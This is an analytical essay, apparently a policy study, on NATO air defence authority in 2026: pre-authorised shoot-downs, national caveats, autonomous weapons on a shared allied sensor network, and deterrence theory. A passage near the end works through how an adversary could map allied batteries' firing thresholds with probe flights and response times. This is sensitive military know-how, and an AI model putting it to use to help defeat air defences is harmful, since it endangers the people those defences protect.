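NATO members mostly keep command of their own forces until a crisis. Air defence has been an exception since 1961, when the allies placed a common system of radars, control centres and weapons under SACEUR. NATO (2025) describes air and missile defence as a continuous mission in peacetime, crisis and conflict. Governments set the policy for this mission through a senior committee that reports to the North Atlantic Council, while officers run the flights.

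NATO's air operations centre in Uedem, Germany, orders alert fighters to take off over the Baltic states, as Defence24's *NATO expands Baltic Air Policing into a defense mission* explains. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no suitable fighters, so other allies send detachments in four-month turns. Elsewhere, allies also keep alert jets under national orders. On January 22, 2026, Swedish and Finnish fighters took off on national orders to meet Russian aircraft near NATO airspace, while the Uedem centre sent up Italian Eurofighters, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Allied air forces demonstrate sustained NATO air policing across eastern flank*.

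NATO called the mission air policing. Its pilots could take off to identify intruders and escort them away, but they did not have permission to shoot. Erich Siegmann, a German general who was chief of staff at NATO's air command, said in Air Force Magazine's *Providing a Clear Message* that policing aircraft could not engage anyone unless they reverted to national command, and that air defence was "something entirely different."

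In practice, authority to fire was less clear-cut by September 2025. General Grynkewich, the current SACEUR, told American senators that the Dutch F-35s that fired over Poland that month were under NATO command and control. At about the same time, Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's military committee, said the decision to fire might rest with the pilot or go up to SACEUR, depending on how dangerous the intruder seemed. Defense One (2025) reported his remarks and Poland's promise to shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission.

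Governments also attach national caveats, which limit how an allied commander may use their forces. A country might lend jets for Baltic patrols but forbid them to fire at crewed aircraft, or lend a missile battery but require it to stay where it is. NATO commanders in Afghanistan worked around dozens of such limits for more than a decade. In RUSI's *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025), the former NATO spokesperson Oana Lungescu said SACEUR should at least know clearly what the limits are.

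Caveats are a nuisance, as commanders tend to say, but they also let a government accept part of a common rule in advance while refusing the rest. If NATO abolished them, some governments would probably lend fewer aircraft. In a short engagement, the most harmful caveat is one that requires the pilot to seek approval from home, because it restores the delay that the common rule was meant to remove. A flat prohibition adds no delay, and the commander can plan around it.

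### The missiles fired towards Turkey

In *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, Jason Hinds (2026), the American general who heads NATO's air command, wanted politicians to decide more in advance. He wrote that modern warfare leaves no room for "burdensome political approval cycles during an engagement", and asked for rules of engagement and political approvals that let air defenders at the front act by themselves. He also wanted artificial intelligence and automation to speed up decisions, and the step from detection to firing to take seconds instead of minutes. He presents these as parts of one programme, but allies could give his pilots wider authority and still refuse to automate firing.

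Events in the south had strengthened his case by the time his article appeared in April. During the American and Israeli war with Iran, NATO defences intercepted Iranian ballistic missiles heading for Turkey on March 4, 9, 13 and 30, 2026. According to the Atlantic Council, Western officials thought some were aimed at Incirlik, an air base that NATO personnel use. Iran denied targeting Turkey.

NATO intercepted a missile on March 4. Its personnel took less than ten minutes to identify the missile, confirm its trajectory, alert defences on land and at sea, and launch an interceptor, according to a spokesman for NATO's military headquarters quoted in Joint Forces News' *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture* (2026). A fragment fell in the Turkish district of Dörtyol and hurt nobody.

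The air commander then raised the readiness of missile defences across the alliance and recommended keeping it there while the danger lasted. SACEUR agreed. The Council discussed the move on March 5 and supported it unanimously. The ambassadors could still have told the commanders to lower the readiness, but they had no decision to make about the interceptor.

Governments can more comfortably let a commander raise the alert level or move a battery than decide when to fire, because ministers can reverse those steps the next morning. Moving a battery is still politically difficult, since it protects one ally by exposing another. After the first interception, NATO sent an American Patriot battery to a radar base in eastern Turkey, where it could not protect Poland or Romania. A government that lets SACEUR move its air defences risks a small version of abandonment. If it lets SACEUR decide when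 they fire, it has more reason to fear entrapment.

### What the Ankara summit adopted

Grynkewich told the Senate Armed Services Committee on March 12 that NATO was rewriting its standing air and missile defence plan for the first time in decades and should finish by the summer. He did not say what would change, according to DefenseScoop's *NATO rewriting integrated air defense plans for the first time in decades* (2026).

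The Baltic mission fired its first shots in 22 years when a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia on May 19. A French Rafale shot down another over Latvia on June 8. Both drones had probably strayed from Ukraine, Sytas reported for Reuters. If so, the first two objects the mission destroyed belonged to a country NATO supports. Destroying them was still reasonable, since a stray drone carrying explosives can kill people wherever it comes from. But the pilots did not need to know whose drone it was before firing, and a rule written for drones would not have to require them to identify its owner.

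In June, Politico reported that allies were preparing to give SACEUR more freedom to move air defences and set alert levels without formal approval from each capital. The proposal would also combine ballistic missile defence with the fighter patrols. According to DroneXL, a NATO official said the missiles fired towards Turkey had made a common approach more urgent. NV's *NATO mulls elevating command authority to shoot down drones* described the plan as giving SACEUR more authority to shoot down drones, but the details that NV and DroneXL repeated from Politico concerned moving weapons and setting their readiness, which is a different power.

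The leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, but NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* does not include the new powers. It lists air and missile defence among the capabilities in which allies are investing and does not mention SACEUR's authority, national caveats or the Baltic mission. Readers have to piece together what the allies adopted from participants' accounts and what NATO did afterwards.

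| Measure | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Updated plan for air and missile defence | Adopted at Ankara; text not public |
| Baltic air policing becomes an air defence mission | Agreed at Ankara; in effect since August |
| Commanders and pilots get wider authority to fire | Announced by Baltic leaders; exact rules not public |
| SACEUR may move air defences and set readiness without formal approval from capitals | Proposed in June; no public confirmation of the final terms |
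| Governments drop their national caveats | Wanted by some officials; caveats still possible |

Several sources confirm the updated plan and the change of mission. The Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara* (2026) announced both on the day the summit ended and said that NATO could now intercept air attacks with its full air defence system. Lithuanian President Gitanas Nausėda said the wider mandate included destroying objects that pose a threat. Lithuania's defence ministry later confirmed that the fighters had switched to the new mission in August, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026). In mid-September, Italian jets on the new mission shot down a drone, probably Russian, over the Kaišiadorys district.

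How freely SACEUR can move weapons is less clear. The Estonian minister spoke of greater flexibility and a higher level of readiness, and the Lithuanian ministry said that the new model lets NATO send air defences more quickly to where it needs them. Both remarks fit the June proposal, but neither the minister nor the ministry said that a capital has lost the right to refuse, so one can infer at most that the allies adopted some version of the proposal.

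Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, from a European defence news service, goes further and describes authority to fire as moving from the capitals to SACEUR, then through Uedem to the cockpit. The direction is right, but the change was less abrupt than that, since Latvia's defence minister said that NATO command had taken the decision to fire on June 8, a month before the summit. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that once someone has identified the threat and checked the danger to people below, nothing now stops the pilot from pressing the button. The same account notes an exception for national caveats, which could be large.

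The change also applies beyond the Baltic. NATO describes it as a gradual upgrade, throughout 2026, of a policing mission that dates from 1961. It makes SACEUR responsible for conducting air defence, but it did not settle where an ally may fire. In December, allies failed to agree on intercepting missiles over Ukraine before they reached Poland, and the new mission evidently does not cover Ukrainian airspace.

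No public account of Ankara says that the allies authorised weapons to fire without a human decision, and Pevkur's description includes a pilot with a thumb on a button.

### Poland's orders in September

On September 17, 2026, Polish controllers tracked a fast object flying towards the border, and Poland's operational commander authorised F-16 pilots to shoot it down if it crossed. The object came down near Yahodyn, on the Ukrainian side, 4 km from the border, according to Großwald's *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone* (2026). A jet drone flying at 600 km/h covers that distance in 24 seconds.

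This order sits between a standing rule and a decision about a single shot. The commander knew which object it was, roughly how fast it was going and where his pilots were. He didn't know whether it would cross the border, and he left that to the pilots. Tracking a target over a neighbour's territory gives a defender no right to fire there, but it gives time to decide what to do at the border. Where radars and friendly neighbours can provide such warning, a government can decide more case by case than the table of flight times suggests.

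Eleven days later Poland went further and decided to let a pilot or the operational commander order a shoot-down based on radar, the boundaries of a no-fly zone and data from Ukraine, without anyone having seen the target (Großwald, *Signal No. 155 · Poland to allow shoot-downs without seeing the target*, 2026). The government had not yet said whether this covered crewed aircraft, or whether the orders would go through NATO's chain of command or only Poland's.

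The rule was changed because a small drone is hard to find by eye at night from a fast jet, and the search uses up minutes the defenders do not have. The main risk is wreckage falling on a village if the rule applies only to drones, but if it also covers crewed aircraft, someone could kill a lost pilot who entered the zone unknowingly, on the evidence of a dot on a screen.

Poland kept a person in charge of the decision, but the change also took away some of the evidence that had made this useful. A pilot who looks at an aircraft can see evidence that an automatic ground battery lacks, such as a row of passenger windows or a damaged wing. If the pilot fires on radar data, a map and a partner's data feed instead, engineers could supply the same information to the battery just as well.

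### What consent to a rule covers

When 32 governments settle a rule in peacetime, they can give real consent because each has time to object, ask for narrower wording, take legal advice, or attach a caveat to the use of its own aircraft. Ministers will probably think of more during three months of argument than they would if woken at two in the morning to decide. Pilots also benefit from knowing beforehand that politicians will stand behind a shot that follows the rule.

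Allies who authorise force in advance lose the chance to judge the particular case. If every ally had approved the border battery's rule beforehand, they would in a formal sense have agreed to shoot down the aircraft with the two airmen, because it met the rule's conditions. But they would have refused if someone had asked them whether to kill two Russians in a light aircraft with a dead radio, perhaps in the week when negotiators were close to a ceasefire.

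Better drafting can shrink this gap but not close it, because drafters have to describe in advance the cases they care about. Grynkewich has said that before anyone shoots down a drone, commanders have to consider where it is, what lies underneath, the danger to people on the ground, and what it threatens. Planners can settle much of the first three beforehand with maps, but what the drone threatens depends on its operators' intentions, which may depend on events in Moscow that day.

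Consent can also outlast the circumstances in which it was given. The nuclear instructions that Johnson narrowed in 1968 were still valid orders, although hardly anyone who had looked at them closely wanted to carry them out. An air defence rule from the summer of 2026 could stay in force through a ceasefire, a change of government or a long period of nervousness in Moscow unless someone remembers to review it. Ministers can set an expiry date for the authority, but commanders dislike such dates, with some reason, because an adversary who learns of one can wait for it.

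### The same rule in the hands of an officer and of a machine

Rules of engagement usually tell an officer what is allowed, and they rarely require firing at every target that qualifies. An officer with permission to fire can wait ten seconds, call NATO's air operations centre at Uedem, or let an aircraft go because something about it seems wrong. An automatic battery fires whenever the conditions hold. Giving the battery the same rule therefore turns a permission into an instruction, so ministers who approved the rule for pilots have not really approved it for the battery.

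Engineers can restore some human discretion by programming the battery to hold fire and alert a person when an aircraft matches the stored profile poorly. This does not protect an aircraft that matches the profile closely but is not what the profile describes.

Twenty batteries running the same software will misclassify the same kind of aircraft in the same way, possibly all on one night, whereas twenty tired officers at separate posts will make different errors, and one of them may notice what the others missed. But engineers can test the software on thousands of recorded radar tracks before anyone switches it on, which they can't do with a nervous officer, and ministers can read the error rates.

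Officers are often worse at applying rules than defenders of human judgement suggest. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recorded data showed that it was climbing. Automatic fire control would have had the right altitude, though whether it would have held fire depends on the rest of its firing rule.

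In March 2003 failures by both software and people led an American Patriot battery in Kuwait to shoot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The system classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the jet's identification signal did not get through. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The British inquiry found that one cause was that the Patriot computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. It also thought that the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. A person made the final decision, under authority that superiors had given in advance, and used the minute to act on the computer's classification. That classification depended on American settings, which British ministers had had no reason to ask about when they approved the mission.

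## Different national rules on one shared network

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had an American crew, software and orders, so investigators knew whose rules it had followed. That would be harder to establish on the network that NATO and the US Army are building along the alliance's eastern border, where a sensor in one country may trigger a weapon in another.

### The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative

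In July 2025 General Christopher Donahue, then commander of the US Army in Europe and Africa, announced a plan to strengthen NATO's ground defences against Russia, beginning in the Baltic states. Defense News (2025) reported that the allies would develop common launchers and standardised data systems for the plan, which NATO now calls the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American campaign group, it grew out of war games that had exposed weaknesses in NATO's forces.

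NATO had relied partly on tripwires on its eastern flank, small forces placed so that an attack on the ally also hits the guarantor. *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (Blanco, 2026), a US Army article, calls tripwires insufficient and argues for denying an attacker its objectives from the opening moments. Stopping an attack at the border leaves governments almost no time, whereas a tripwire leaves them some because it works by making a later response more likely.

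The plan includes a strip in front of the allied troops where only uncrewed systems would operate. Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's Allied Land Command said that machines there would take the risks instead of soldiers, according to Ruitenberg's *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around 'autonomous zone'* (2026). In January, General Thomas Lowin, NATO's deputy chief of staff for operations, described the strip as a buffer in front of a "hot zone" of traditional combat. In AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026), he said the sensors could activate drones, semi-autonomous combat vehicles, ground robots and automatic air defences.

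A shared data network, which officials call the data backbone, connects all this. An official told Stars and Stripes (2026) that allies "dial in" to it like a radio channel, so each country needs only one connection to send and receive live data. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* that planning papers leaked to the German tabloid Bild describe a network from Finland to Romania in which another node takes over if one fails. The Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva, also summarising Bild, adds that every ally would see the data at the same time and that commanders could quickly learn which country had the best means to respond.

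Gent said the sensors should "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". An effector is anything that acts on a target, from a missile to a radio jammer. For example, microphones in Lithuania might pick up a drone, and a gun in Latvia might fire at it before any Latvian radar had found it.

NATO's land command is aiming for a first counter-drone capability in 2027, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*. Eight countries are in the first group. Latvia, one of the eight, hosted trials in October to see whether equipment from different suppliers could work together, according to Teige (2026) in *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*. Teige describes the benefit as a shared warning and a common picture of what is happening, which is much less than automatic fire across a border.

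Some officers want to go further soon. On December 3, 2026, Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of the US Army in Europe and Africa, described "autonomous kill webs at scale". In his example, satellites detect a target, ground robots and tethered drones locate it, and strike drones destroy it, all through a single control station. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Army Working To Establish Data-Sharing 'Kill Web' Across NATO's Eastern Flank* that the army has put this into its 2027 exercises.

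### What officials promise about human approval

Lowin said that any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility". TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* (2026) reports a stricter promise that human operators will have the final say on whether a drone may strike. Major Ben Schiff, who manages the data backbone, told TechRadar that people decide what a drone does but don't need to fly it, because the army doesn't have a million pilots.

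A promise to keep a human in the loop is easy to confuse with a promise to keep a human responsible. A human is in the loop if an operator has the final say on each strike. But a commander who switched a battery to automatic days ago is still responsible for what it shoots today, so Lowin's wording would allow a weapon to fire without anyone approving the strike.

The number of targets will make the stricter promise harder to keep. Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, an American officer in Europe, told Army Times (2026) that his command might have to process 1,500 targets a day, which he called "beyond the human scope". That is one target every 58 seconds, but with twenty officers on duty at any time, each would have about 19 minutes per target, long enough to approve or refuse a strike that someone else has prepared. Pickler's figure is therefore a good reason to automate the search for targets but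 not the approval of strikes, at least until many targets appear at once.

NATO is also working on software for this search. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops new methods for the alliance, describes a project that would reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000. Staff would enter rules of engagement and "legal thresholds" into the automated system, and human judgment would remain "the ultimate authority". The description leaves out what staff should enter when the allies' thresholds differ.

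NATO nations differ in how far they permit autonomous sensors to fire weapons, and Gent named these differences as one of the remaining hurdles. He is responsible for bringing new technology into allied land forces, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Under the AUKUS defence technology partnership, the Australian, British and American navies have already steered one another's uncrewed craft in trials at sea. These trials, called Maritime Big Play, have since turned towards shared command software and a common technical baseline, according to an essay in Global Security Review. Firing another navy's weapons would be a much bigger step than steering its boats. If a British sailor someday controls an armed Australian boat, the sailor will have British orders, but the boat's software may impose Australian limits. The essay points out that the programme has not produced a clear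 statement of each country's rules of engagement that a combined force could rely on.

### The rules on paper

A state's authority threshold is the point at which its rules let a system fire without a further human decision. Governments rarely publish this threshold, so outsiders try to work it out from their published general policies.

The best-known policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2023 text requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The 2023 text may already be out of date, because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 required a new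 version by early September.

The directive requires a system to stay within what its commander and operator intended or pause and ask a person, and it requires senior officials to approve some weapons before development and again before fielding, according to the trade site Warrior Maven. But it mainly governs which weapons the United States may build and field. On when to fire, the Department of Defense's summary refers users to the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. The rules of engagement set the threshold for firing and are usually secret.

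In June 2026 a Senate committee endorsed a draft law that would make the phrase about human judgment legally binding, the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The Department of Defense's text also leaves a gap for a shared network because it excludes unarmed platforms. Read literally, it would not cover an American reconnaissance drone that sends a target's position to a Latvian gun, since the drone carries no weapon and the gun isn't American. CSIS argues that governments should treat the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would make sense on the eastern border, where the software may have more influence on what gets shot than the drone or the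 gun.

Germany and the United States may disagree less about a border battery than their public statements suggest, though Germany's look much stricter. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to work for an international ban. However, the agreement was a political programme that didn't set rules for when gun crews may fire, and the government that signed it left office in 2025. At the United Nations, Germany has argued since 2022, along with France and several other allies, for banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons. Under that approach, a gun that fires automatically while a soldier watches it would probably be regulated rather than banned.

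Front-line states tell the public more about their weapons than about their thresholds for using them. *Latvia sends mobile intercept units to Russian border* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Latvia was about to send teams with interceptor drones to its border. The article describes where the drones would be but not what a team needs to know before launching one. Poland's September decision on shooting at unseen targets was more specific.

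NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. They cover lawfulness, responsibility, traceability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes their standards for human control as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility".

| Text | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
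|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | When a weapon may fire, which rules of engagement settle |
| British policy on military AI (2024) | "Appropriate human oversight" | How much oversight is appropriate |
| German coalition agreement (2021) | No lethal weapons entirely without human control | Whether watching an automatic gun counts as control |
| Polish decision (September 2026) | A pilot or commander orders the shot | Whether it covers crewed aircraft |
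| NATO's principles (2021, revised 2024) | "Clear human responsibility" | Which person, and in which country |

Suppose one ally requires an officer to approve every shot, while its neighbour lets a battery fire by itself inside a block of airspace that a colonel has approved. Both have a responsible person, a legal review, a log and an off switch, so both comply with every NATO principle. These principles are sensible, but when a drone flies along the two countries' border, they don't settle which country's rule to follow.

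### Whose threshold governs?

Oktenli (2026), who also wrote the Global Security Review essay, argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has standardised its machines without standardising the authority under which they act. He imagines three allies on one network. One requires a person to authorise each engagement, another permits automatic fire within an approved box, and the third treats the same shot as routine self-defence. A cautious ally might learn afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules would have forbidden. He adds that this is not yet a crisis.

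The allies' rules need not conflict on such a network, although Oktenli writes that they "collide". US Army commanders say that the data backbone could let allies share data freely while keeping control of their own operations (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army officials want unique 'data backbone' to power NATO eastern defense*). If every weapon follows its owner's rule, one country's gun can fire while its neighbour's does not, and neither country has broken a rule. This settles whose threshold governs the shot, but not who is responsible for a mistake.

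Oktenli names three candidates: the state that owns the weapon, the state whose sensors and data cued it, and the commander who set the network's threshold for engagement. For example, a Latvian gun might shoot down a light aircraft that Lithuanian microphones had classified as a drone, after a Danish officer at a multinational headquarters had set how sure the software must be before it alerts a gun.

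Latvia is the obvious state to hold responsible, because its forces fired and it could have kept the gun switched off, although its crew may have had no means of checking the Lithuanian data within a few seconds. Lithuania knew best how often its microphones confuse a small propeller aircraft with a drone, but it may not have known that this particular signal would set off a gun. Under international law, a state that assists another's unlawful act is normally responsible only if it knew the circumstances. The Danish officer came closest to deciding how many mistakes the network would make, perhaps months earlier and without a particular aircraft in mind.

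Several governments can be responsible at once. Courts and inquiries often divide blame, and the British inquiry into the Tornado found faults in both machines and procedures. The harder problem is political, because before the shot each government could reasonably believe that another was checking.

Oktenli argues that the military chain of command does not settle whether the commander is responsible, because the whole purpose of machine speed is to remove the commander's deliberate decision. He points to NATO's targeting doctrine, a phased process with points at which a commander has to decide, and says that autonomous engagement is meant to move faster than that process.

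His answer works for the moment of firing but not for the preparation, when an identifiable service member switched the battery on, drew the box and chose the settings. Air defenders have also long used a faster method than the targeting process he cites. A commander sets a status for all batteries in an area. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything they have not identified as friendly. One order can thus set a common threshold for batteries from several countries without anyone having to decide on each shot.

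The chain of command therefore resolves more than Oktenli acknowledges, especially in air defence, which SACEUR now conducts for the whole alliance. National caveats still limit it. In peacetime, many of the army drones and robots along the border will also remain under national command, so a Latvian and a Lithuanian officer may have no common superior below their prime ministers. A sensor's owner can be outside the chain if it only supplies data. Major General Norrie promises that every nation will keep "ownership and control of its own data", but Lithuania can't take back the signal once it has reached the Latvian gun.

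### Twelve drones in 45 seconds

Suppose twelve drones approach a town near a border, and the defenders have 45 seconds to order their shots. They have enough guns, and every shot hits. One officer must look at each target and approve it, which takes 20 seconds. The officer can approve only two targets in time, so ten drones get through. An automatic battery can engage all twelve.

| Rule | Time needed for twelve drones | Engaged within 45 seconds |
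|---|---|---|
| One officer approves each drone | 240 seconds | 2 |
| Six officers approve two drones each | 40 seconds | 12 |
| One officer approves the whole group | 20 seconds | 12 |
| The battery fires by itself | A few seconds | 12 |

Comparing only the first and last rows of the example exaggerates the choice between human approval and a working defence. A government that insists on approving each target can pay for more officers. It would need six on duty at every such battery, day and night, which is expensive but not unreasonable around a capital city. Or it can let one officer approve the drones as a group. That arguably still counts as approving an engagement, since one engagement can cover several targets, but the officer would have less than two seconds for each drone.

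If the defenders have only one officer and keep the strict rule, ten drones reach the town. The government may have good legal and moral reasons for the rule, but its neighbours are entitled to ask about it, particularly if the town is in their territory.

Under the automatic rule, an ally can contribute to an attack it did not consent to. Suppose one of the twelve objects is a light aircraft that has strayed into the group, and the battery shoots it down with the rest. An ally that requires human approval may have supplied the radar data, and so helped to kill a pilot in a way that its parliament had refused to allow.

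The strict rule protects the pilot mostly because the officer runs out of time. If the officer takes the objects in random order, the chance of reaching the light aircraft among the first two is one in six. Five times out of six, the officer never gets to the aircraft, and nine of the eleven drones get through for the same reason.

Suppose both countries join one network, with software that assigns each target to whichever weapon can deal with it soonest. Because the strict country's gun has to wait for an officer, the software would assign at least ten of the twelve drones to the other country's automatic gun. The looser rule would then govern most of the shooting, even though no government chose it for the alliance and the strict country kept its own rule. Oktenli proposes applying the strictest ally's rule to the whole network. That would prevent this outcome, but with a single officer,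 ten drones would again reach the town.

Allies had a similar arrangement in Afghanistan, where commanders gave dangerous tasks to the contingents whose governments allowed them, and the other contingents stayed in the coalition. This was arguably a fair division of labour. But a commander knew which contingent was getting the task and could telephone its capital, whereas the software would sort the targets in less than a second.

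### How an adversary could learn the thresholds

Differences between allies' rules also help an adversary who discovers them. Global Security Review warns that an opponent could design provocations that one member's systems would answer and another's would not, then use the pattern of responses to learn the rules and where the alliance hesitates.

An adversary can find a simple firing threshold in a few flights. Suppose a battery fires at any drone that crosses the border by more than a set distance, and the adversary knows only that this limit is between 0 and 16 km. It sends a cheap, unarmed drone 8 km in. If the battery fires, the limit is at most 8 km, and the next drone goes 4 km in. If it doesn't fire, the next drone goes 12 km in. Each flight halves the range of possible limits, so four flights narrow it to 1 km. The adversary can then vary the drone's height, speed or size, and repeat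 the procedure in the next country.

An automatic battery's consistency makes it easier for ministers to test, but also easier for an enemy to study. People are harder to read because they are inconsistent. If an officer applies the same limit only 70 percent of the time, an adversary that goes with the majority result would need about nine flights at each step to be right 90 percent of the time. That is 36 flights, compared with four against an automatic battery, and the adversary would still have only about a two-in-three chance of getting all four steps right.

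An adversary can learn more from response times. A battery that always fires three seconds after a drone crosses a line almost certainly does so without human approval, while one that takes between 20 and 60 seconds probably needs an officer's approval. The adversary could send a large attack through the sector with the officer, since that defence is easier to overwhelm. It could also send a crewed vehicle that looks like a drone towards the automatic battery, and leave the allies to argue about the death.

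Global Security Review says that the probing "will not be hypothetical" and cites Chinese maritime militias, dangerous interceptions of aircraft, and Russian pressure on NATO in the air and under the sea. These cases show that both countries test how people respond. It is reasonable to infer that they will also try to map the settings of machines, but they would find little to map unless allied batteries fired automatically in peacetime.

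The method also has weaknesses. When a drone flies 8 km into Latvia and nobody shoots, the adversary can't tell whether the rule forbade shooting, the radar missed the drone, or an officer held fire to avoid dropping wreckage on a farm. The allies can change the settings between flights, or leave some intruders alone on purpose. The flights also push allied governments to settle their differences. Gent said that drone incursions in peacetime were forcing more and more nations to work out in real time whether to shoot and where the drone might land.

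## Whether automation makes a guarantee more credible

An adversary that maps a battery's firing limit in four flights learns where it can fly safely, but also that the battery will fire at almost anything beyond that limit. Some deterrence theorists would count this as a gain for the defenders. People doubt a guarantor's promise mainly because its leaders could change their minds when the attack comes, and a weapon that fires by itself gives them no time to do so.

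### The advantage of having no choice

The argument comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) examined threats that would hurt the threatener as well as the target. Suppose a state threatens war if a rival seizes a town. Once the town has fallen, a war would hurt the threatener more than losing the town, so it would do better not to fight. A rival that foresees this will ignore the threat and seize the town.

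Schelling's remedy was for the threatener to give up its choice in advance and make sure the rival knows. In the game of chicken, the usual illustration, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) likewise lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The first is to bind oneself irrevocably, and the others are to put up a forfeit, to leave the victim unsure what would be rational, and to seem irrational.

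Schelling also described a threat that "leaves something to chance", in which the threatener raises the risk of a disaster without having to choose one. If two climbers are roped together on a mountain and one threatens to jump, the other won't believe it, because both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, where a slip might kill them both, and the other may give in to end the risk.

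Both arguments seem to favour autonomous weapons. An automatic response leaves a guarantor no time to back out. If machines on both sides are exchanging fire, an adversary may also fear a war with the United States that nobody in Washington chose.

The two arguments require different weapons, though. A commitment works best when the adversary knows exactly what the weapon will do, whereas a threat that relies on chance requires the adversary to be partly unsure. The less predictable weapon also lacks much of the restraint that the guarantee depends on.

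The first argument also has a gap, because allies worry mostly about hesitation in Washington, while the battery on the border belongs to the ally. A government whose town is about to be hit usually wants to shoot. It may still hesitate because it fears falling wreckage or Moscow's reaction. Automation would remove that hesitation, but it wouldn't affect the American decision about whether to join a war.

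The United States could station its own automatic battery on the ally's territory. An attack would then trigger American fire without anyone consulting the White House. But the president would be committed only to the first few seconds of fighting, and could refuse to send anything more.

### Tied hands and sunk costs

Political scientists usually sort such commitments using a distinction from *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997). Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they fail to follow through. For example, voters may punish a president who publicly promises to defend Estonia and then abandons it. Leaders sink costs when they spend money up front that they can't recover whatever they do later, for instance by mobilising troops.

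A sunk cost is evidence that a government cares, because an indifferent one would not have paid it, but it doesn't affect which choice is best once the attack comes. Tying its hands does affect that choice, because it makes backing down worse for the government. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, although this also created a greater risk of war.

Buying autonomous weapons and sending them to an ally is a sunk cost, but often a small one, because much of the appeal of these weapons is that they are cheap. When the cost is small, a half-hearted guarantor can afford this signal of commitment almost as easily as a determined guarantor can.

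Switching the force to automatic comes closer to tying the government's hands, though it works differently from a public promise. The government can no longer back down from one engagement, but backing down from the wider conflict remains about as damaging as before, and might even become less so. If a general ordered the shot, the government has to defend or disown him, but if a battery fired by itself, ministers can blame the software and apologise.

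Some evidence suggests that public promises protect allies better than hardware does. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, found that countries with defence pacts with nuclear powers were less often the targets of violent military disputes, and that stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's territory did not add to this protection. Guarantors choose whom to protect and where to put weapons, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of a pact from the reasons for signing it. The finding still counts against the idea that a guarantor can make up for a doubtful promise by sending more equipment.

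### How much a reliable local response adds

A simple model helps to show how much automation could contribute. An adversary expects to gain G from an attack. The ally's own forces respond with probability pL and inflict a cost CL. The guarantor responds with probability pG and inflicts a cost CG. All the probabilities are the adversary's estimates. The adversary holds back when

pL × CL + pG × CG > G

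which means that its belief in the guarantor has to satisfy

pG > (G − pL × CL) / CG

In this example, G is 10, CL is 4 and CG is 60. The numbers are invented, but a large gap between CL and CG is reasonable when a small country relies on a superpower.

| Local defence | pL | CL | pG must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews who may hesitate | 0.5 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Automatic battery | 0.95 | 4 | 0.10 |
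| Battery that always responds | 1 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Automatic battery that does twice the damage | 0.95 | 8 | 0.04 |

With hesitant crews, the adversary expects a local loss of 2, so the threat of the guarantor's intervention has to supply the other 8 needed to offset the adversary's gain of 10. The adversary must therefore believe that the probability of intervention is at least 8/60, or about 0.13. Automating the battery raises the expected local loss to 3.8 and lowers the required probability to 6.2/60, or about 0.10. Automation nearly doubles the reliability of the ally's defence, but the adversary still has to think intervention almost as likely as before. If it thinks the guarantor will stay out, even a battery that never fails won't deter it, because it expects to lose only 4 and gain 10.

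The benefit is also easy to lose. If the adversary's estimate of pG drops by three percentage points, its expected loss from attacking falls by 1.8, the same amount that automation had added. A few remarks from Washington about not fighting over an ally's software might cause a drop that large.

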